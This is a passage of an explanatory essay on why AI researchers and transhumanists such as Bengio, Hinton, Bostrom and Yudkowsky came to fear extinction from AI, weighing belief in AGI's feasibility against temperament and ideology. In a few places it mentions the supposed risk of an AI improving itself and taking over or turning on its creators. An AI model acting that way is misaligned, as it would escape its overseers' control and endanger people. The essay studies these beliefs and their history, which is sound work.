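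LeCun had seen the same progress as Bengio and Hinton and had the same history of backing an unpopular approach. After 2023 he disagreed with them, his closest colleagues, so he doesn't seem to have feared standing alone. But he trusted people to notice a danger and stop, which Bengio and Hinton doubted because companies and countries compete. LeCun had a reason to prefer the comforting view because he worked for Meta, which was building AI, but Hinton had also worked for such a company, Google, for about a decade before he changed his mind.

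Three prizewinners are too few to learn anything from on their own, but LeCun's case resembles those of Goertzel and the sceptical forecasters. In each case, people who believed AGI was coming could still disagree about what its makers would do.

Other people worry a great deal about AI without thinking AGI is near. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But when Hinton claimed that neural networks now work well, Marcus replied that they make random mistakes and "cannot be trusted". When AI leaders warned of extinction that May, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that critics wanted attention for existing harms, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Krueger had a similar worry as a student, when he feared that stupid algorithms would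 run everything, and he had it before he expected human-level AI in his lifetime.

These critics support the feasibility explanation more than they undermine it. They are plainly willing to annoy powerful companies and raise alarms, but mostly about things other than extinction, and many say they doubt AGI is coming. If people had kept quiet about extinction because they lacked courage, the field's most outspoken critics should have been among the first to warn about it. Some also distrust the people who give that warning, which would keep them from joining in whatever they believed about AGI.

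Fisher and Severini argue that opinions on whether AGI will transform society depend largely on assumptions that technical knowledge can't settle, such as how far to extend a historical trend. If so, researchers who looked at the same language models in 2023 could reasonably reach different forecasts, and temperament could influence which they chose. Temperament would then still be a cause of belief, as in Case A.

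### Worry became respectable at the same time

Talk of extinction from AI also stopped seeming ridiculous in the spring of 2023. In April, Krueger complained that the White House press secretary had been unable to suppress her laughter when a reporter asked about it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Krueger, who had been called crazy at the start of the decade, had proposed the statement. Less than two weeks after it was published, the UN Secretary-General cited the warnings as a reason for global rules on AI.

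This is the kind of joint statement whose absence had reassured Dylan Matthews in 2015. People who had worried privately for years could now say so alongside respected figures. The temperament explanation predicts that alarm would spread at this point because conventional people no longer needed courage to express it, and the feasibility explanation predicts the same because they now believed AGI was feasible. Concern became respectable and AGI came to seem feasible within months of each other, so the growth in public concern can't by itself favour either explanation.

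A made-up example shows that the number of researchers who voice alarm may not reveal whether beliefs have changed. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, 50 expect AGI soon, a fifth of those are alarmed, and a tenth of the alarmed say so, which makes one person. Later, 400 expect AGI soon, a fifth of those are alarmed, and half of the alarmed say so, which makes 40. The same rise from one to 40 would occur if nobody's beliefs had changed, but 80 researchers had been alarmed all along and the share of them willing to say so had risen from about 1% to 50%.

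The decade Krueger describes partly separates the two explanations, because the worry gained some respectability before AGI seemed near. Between 2014 and 2016, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Russell took up the worry and a major conference hosted a workshop on it, but AGI still looked remote to most researchers. By Krueger's account, they became polite about the worry but didn't share it. When language models improved, prominent researchers became worried within months. This sequence favours the feasibility explanation, although the worry had gained only limited respectability by 2016. Colleagues thought it acceptable for a few people to study the problem, but none of the three most admired researchers in deep learning shared the alarm.

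The survey results point the other way, since support for safety research rose during the years when forecasts did not change. Both could be true if respectability mainly makes people willing to approve of other people's work on a problem, while a nearer date makes them change their own. Bengio fits this pattern. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, but he continued his own research until his forecast changed.

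The order of events in 2023 also favours the feasibility explanation for Bengio. His concern grew during the winter, and he signed the March letter before Hinton left Google, so he wasn't waiting for Hinton. He did have more than 1,000 co-signatories, and Russell had been speaking publicly for a decade. But if deep-learning researchers regarded Russell as a relic, his example gave Bengio less cover than it might seem. Hinton's case is less clear, because Bengio and many others had already spoken out by the time he did in May. The Associated Press (2023) reported that week that Bengio was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns.

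By 2026 it was no longer possible to test the two explanations cleanly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher, and that the public was shocked to learn this after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning. A July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies is further evidence that concern is common among the people who build these systems. They presumably take AGI more seriously than almost anyone, so their concern fits the feasibility explanation. But many of them also work among colleagues who already worry, and some chose AI because of the risk. An employee who signs a letter that her friends have signed may be reacting to what she has seen in her own work or to her colleagues' opinions.

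## The transhumanist background the early worriers shared

The people who first worried about AI also had like-minded company. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in the extropians mailing list in the 1990s, whose members shared an interest in transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human biological limits. If that circle gave its members both a belief that AGI was feasible and reasons to fear it, the belief and the fear would occur together even if neither the belief nor a contrarian temperament did much to cause the fear.

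### Two students and a mailing list

In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher then called Max O'Connor, and a fellow student at the University of Southern California started a magazine called *Extropy*. They later founded the Extropy Institute and helped to run the email list. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that the founders were two graduate students with no money. He named Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants, and said that many ideas people now consider prophetic came up on the list in the early 1990s. He is a good witness to who took part, but he was answering a suggestion that the Extropians had accomplished little, and he seems to have overstated his case by crediting them with developing neural networks, which are decades older.

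*Cosmos-Politanism*, a 2024 history by Bell and Taillandier that draws on the list's archives, describes the Extropians' politics as strongly libertarian. Max More thought free markets were the best way to coordinate people, and most Extropians wanted private contracts and companies to replace the state altogether. They hoped to live this way in space eventually, and on the high seas in the meantime. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, they regarded the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, as their "greatest enemy" and accused it of "safety fascism". Given these views, they seem unlikely people to call for caution about a new technology.

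They did have a particular reason to think AGI was feasible. As the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology explains, transhumanists hold that the human mind is ultimately information, which a computer could process as well as a brain does. Anyone who accepts this can easily believe that machines could think and might one day make biological humans obsolete. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was particularly interested in copying human minds into computers, which might let people escape death.

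The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes how Bostrom came to this circle. As a teenager in 1989, Bostrom took a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing and came away determined to spend his life studying. He left school and worked through the syllabuses at home. Later, in the little spare time he had while studying for several degrees, he emailed and met other transhumanists. He often corresponded with Yudkowsky, whom Ough calls a "brilliant, disagreeable young autodidact". A defender of the temperament explanation could reasonably cite Ough's descriptions of both men as evidence.

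The early members had agreed to keep their messages private, and the public archives begin only in 1996. So it is hard to check whether anyone on the list was already alarmed about AI in 1992, or how the others responded.

### How extinction entered transhumanist writing

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has traced how transhumanists came to write warnings of catastrophe as well as utopias. Her essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* argues that their stories about humanity's successors have changed. Some are about revolution, others about gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology, and others about reducing risks so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term.

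Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, connects transhumanist visions of the future to different liberal ideas about what drives history: individuals' freedom to remake themselves with technology, the market's capacity to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of people's interests over the long term. Someone who adds up interests this way will soon notice that extinction would remove most of the total.

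Bostrom is the clearest example of the change. In 1998 he and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to welcome people who weren't libertarians and partly to make the subject academically respectable. By Bell and Taillandier's account, he then developed two arguments that fitted badly with the Extropians' politics. The first was that people usually learn to handle dangerous technologies by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. The second was that a company has little to gain from preventing extinction, even if humanity would gain a great deal. He therefore wanted states to cooperate against such risks. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a country's sovereignty.

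Max More, by contrast, devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, which he calls disastrous. Transhumanists as a whole therefore didn't become alarmed, and Bostrom belonged to a branch that already doubted whether markets and free individuals would solve every problem. Perhaps that doubt made it easier to become alarmed. But Yudkowsky was still repeating the standard arguments against government control of technology after he had begun work on Friendly AI, so such doubt can't have been essential. A history of published ideas can't show why their authors came to hold them, or how many readers agreed.

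### What members gained besides a belief in AGI

The extropians list made it normal to reason about the far future, so a person who had just accepted that AGI was possible would naturally ask what happened next. The remark that shocked David Krueger's labmates in Montreal would probably have started a discussion there. An agreeable person who wanted to fit in could have become alarmed just by following the conversation. Still, the habit only led people to ask what a superintelligence would do, and when Yudkowsky asked in 1996, he was delighted with his answer.

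Transhumanists also had a moral reason to care about humanity's long-run survival. CASTAC (2017), a blog by anthropologists of science and technology, points out that Bostrom valued humankind's potential to develop into something posthuman, so he would consider anything that thwarted that development a catastrophe. Ough reports that in about 2001 Bostrom was writing that machine intelligence and nanotechnology might thwart it. Someone with his hopes stood to lose an enormously valuable future as well as everyone then alive.

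Concern for the far future adds most to alarm when the danger seems unlikely. About 6 billion people were alive in 2000, so a 1% chance that AI would kill them all meant an expected loss of 60 million lives, which could alarm someone who didn't care about posthumans. At a chance of one in a billion, the expected loss was 6 lives, and most people would have ignored it. But Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and counting them raises the expected loss at one in a billion to 10⁴⁹ lives. The founders of the early institutions thought the risk was high, so they didn't need to count future people to be alarmed. Concern for the far future may have influenced them more by making extinction seem far worse than other disasters, and preventing it a better use of their careers.

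The same concern could also make them want AGI. If never becoming posthuman is itself a catastrophe, giving up AGI forever would be a terrible loss, and the obvious aim is to build it safely. The Singularity Institute had this aim for most of its early period.

Finally, some members could work without the usual demands of an academic career. Brian Atkins's money let Yudkowsky study AI full time without answering to a university department. Bostrom was an academic, but in 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The first grant covered a few people for three years. Ough writes that Bostrom tried to protect his staff from the usual demands of a university. They didn't have to teach, and over time they were under less pressure to publish in the traditional way. Sandberg joined the institute, as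 did Eric Drexler, another Extropian, who had helped found the study of nanotechnology.

This arrangement could let a fairly timid person study human extinction without risking a promotion, though temporary contracts made the work less secure than a conventional post. But temperament may have influenced who joined. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted people willing and able to work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology", and such people may be more contrarian than most academics.

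The dates also limit how much independence can explain. Bostrom was writing about human extinction several years before he had the protection of an institute. For its first few years, the institute mostly studied the ethics of human enhancement. According to Ough, its staff gave AI more attention in the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing and the long slump in AI research was ending. They had been free to focus on AI all along, but they turned to it more when powerful AI began to look more feasible.

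In a racist message to the list, which Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* quotes, Bostrom remarked that he and many other members would appreciate a provocative style of speaking that might work less well with people "out there". He later apologised for the message, though Émile Torres, who wrote the article, thinks he failed to withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. The remark is about style, not AI, but it suggests that voicing a shocking opinion on the list didn't take much courage and that the list attracted people who enjoyed such opinions.

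### Ideology and religion

Critics of the AI industry use the same background to argue that concern about AI is a product of ideology. Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, use the term "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a top priority). In a 2024 paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come largely from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people.

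That mainly explains why people want AGI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres extends it to explain why some people fear AGI. On this account, believers expected AGI to create a utopia with trillions of people living among the stars. As AGI seemed to get closer, some of them began to worry that it would turn on its creators and destroy the utopia too. If Torres is right, people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it share the same hopes but disagree about how likely AGI is to fulfill them.

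Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, argues in a working paper that effective altruists strategically turned transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while still advocating the same technologies. Even if they did, their strategy could explain how the worry spread but not how it started. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the danger by 2002, about a decade before the slump in AI research ended. Neither longtermism nor effective altruism, which began in about 2009, existed as a movement then.

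Critics who blame ideology also have to say which transhumanist belief leads to fear of machines. Bell and Taillandier show that transhumanists have included Marxists who wanted to abolish capitalism, liberals who trusted international institutions and Extropians who wanted to abolish the state. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

Torres also describes transhumanism as a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope that traditional religion provides. In this account, people will build paradise themselves, cryonics offers a form of resurrection, and AGI is either a god or a demon. Zack Davis, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, made the comparison himself in his diary at 17, writing that dreams of a "technotopia" were a lot like stories of salvation, only more plausible.

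In August 2025 Davis tried to persuade the journalist Cade Metz that the comparison to religion doesn't explain much. Ray Kurzweil's promises of immortality and abundance look far more like a religion than Yudkowsky's essays on probability do, yet it was Yudkowsky who built a lasting community. Davis thought many technical people had read the arguments and found them credible. He wrote that they group AI risk with global warming and asteroid strikes.

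Davis was defending his own community, and his argument about Kurzweil is about why the ideas spread, not why Yudkowsky first held them. His stronger point is that if machines are going to improve themselves until they far surpass people, they will do so even if the prediction resembles an old story, so the resemblance can't show that the prediction is false.

The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight to give the people who hold it. If members of the circle would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of danger, and an outsider has to judge their arguments directly. Similarly, the fact that some people dismissed the danger for reasons of their own, as Bengio says he once did, does not show that AI is dangerous.

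### Most transhumanists were hopeful

Most transhumanists seem to have been optimists, so a transhumanist background was probably not enough to produce alarm. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* describes a faith that enhancement technologies will do more good than harm, and says that anyone who found the dangers greater would seem to be going against the ideology. In 2015 an essay on the website of IEET, which Bostrom had co-founded, called his way of thinking about existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Even Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4, advertised a discussion of "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

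Transhumanists also helped fund AGI research. Salon reports that Demis Hassabis followed Peter Thiel home after the 2010 Singularity Summit and asked him to fund DeepMind, and that Thiel, already a major donor to the Singularity Institute, gave $1.85 million.

Yudkowsky's own history is the hardest fact to reconcile with this explanation. By the end of 2000 he was already independent, concerned about human survival and used to thinking about the far future, but he didn't become really alarmed about AI until late 2002. Goertzel came from the same circle and remains hopeful. In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could suddenly improve itself and take over.

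The background could still be important. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 100 people on the extropians list became alarmed about AI, compared with 1 in 100,000 similarly educated people elsewhere. Members would then be a thousand times as likely to be alarmed, even though 99% of them stayed calm. Part of that difference might come from the kind of person who joined. Nobody seems to have counted the alarmed members.

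Wiener and Bengio became alarmed without a transhumanist background. Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, told Metz in 2025 that taxi drivers and people in shops responded more sensibly than educated elites, because they felt strongly that humans shouldn't make themselves extinct. This is an activist's impression, and his listeners had already heard of ChatGPT. But if he is right, people don't need a theory of posthuman destiny to object to extinction once someone convinces them it could happen.

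Within the transhumanist circle, people who were worried about AI and people who were hopeful seem to have disagreed mainly about whether greater intelligence would bring greater kindness. Bostrom doubted it by 1998 and Yudkowsky came to doubt it later, while Goertzel still thinks the two tend to go together. A few well-known people are too small a sample to establish a general pattern. Someone might be able to test it by searching the surviving archives for members who expected AGI and comparing their beliefs about intelligence and morality with how worried they were.
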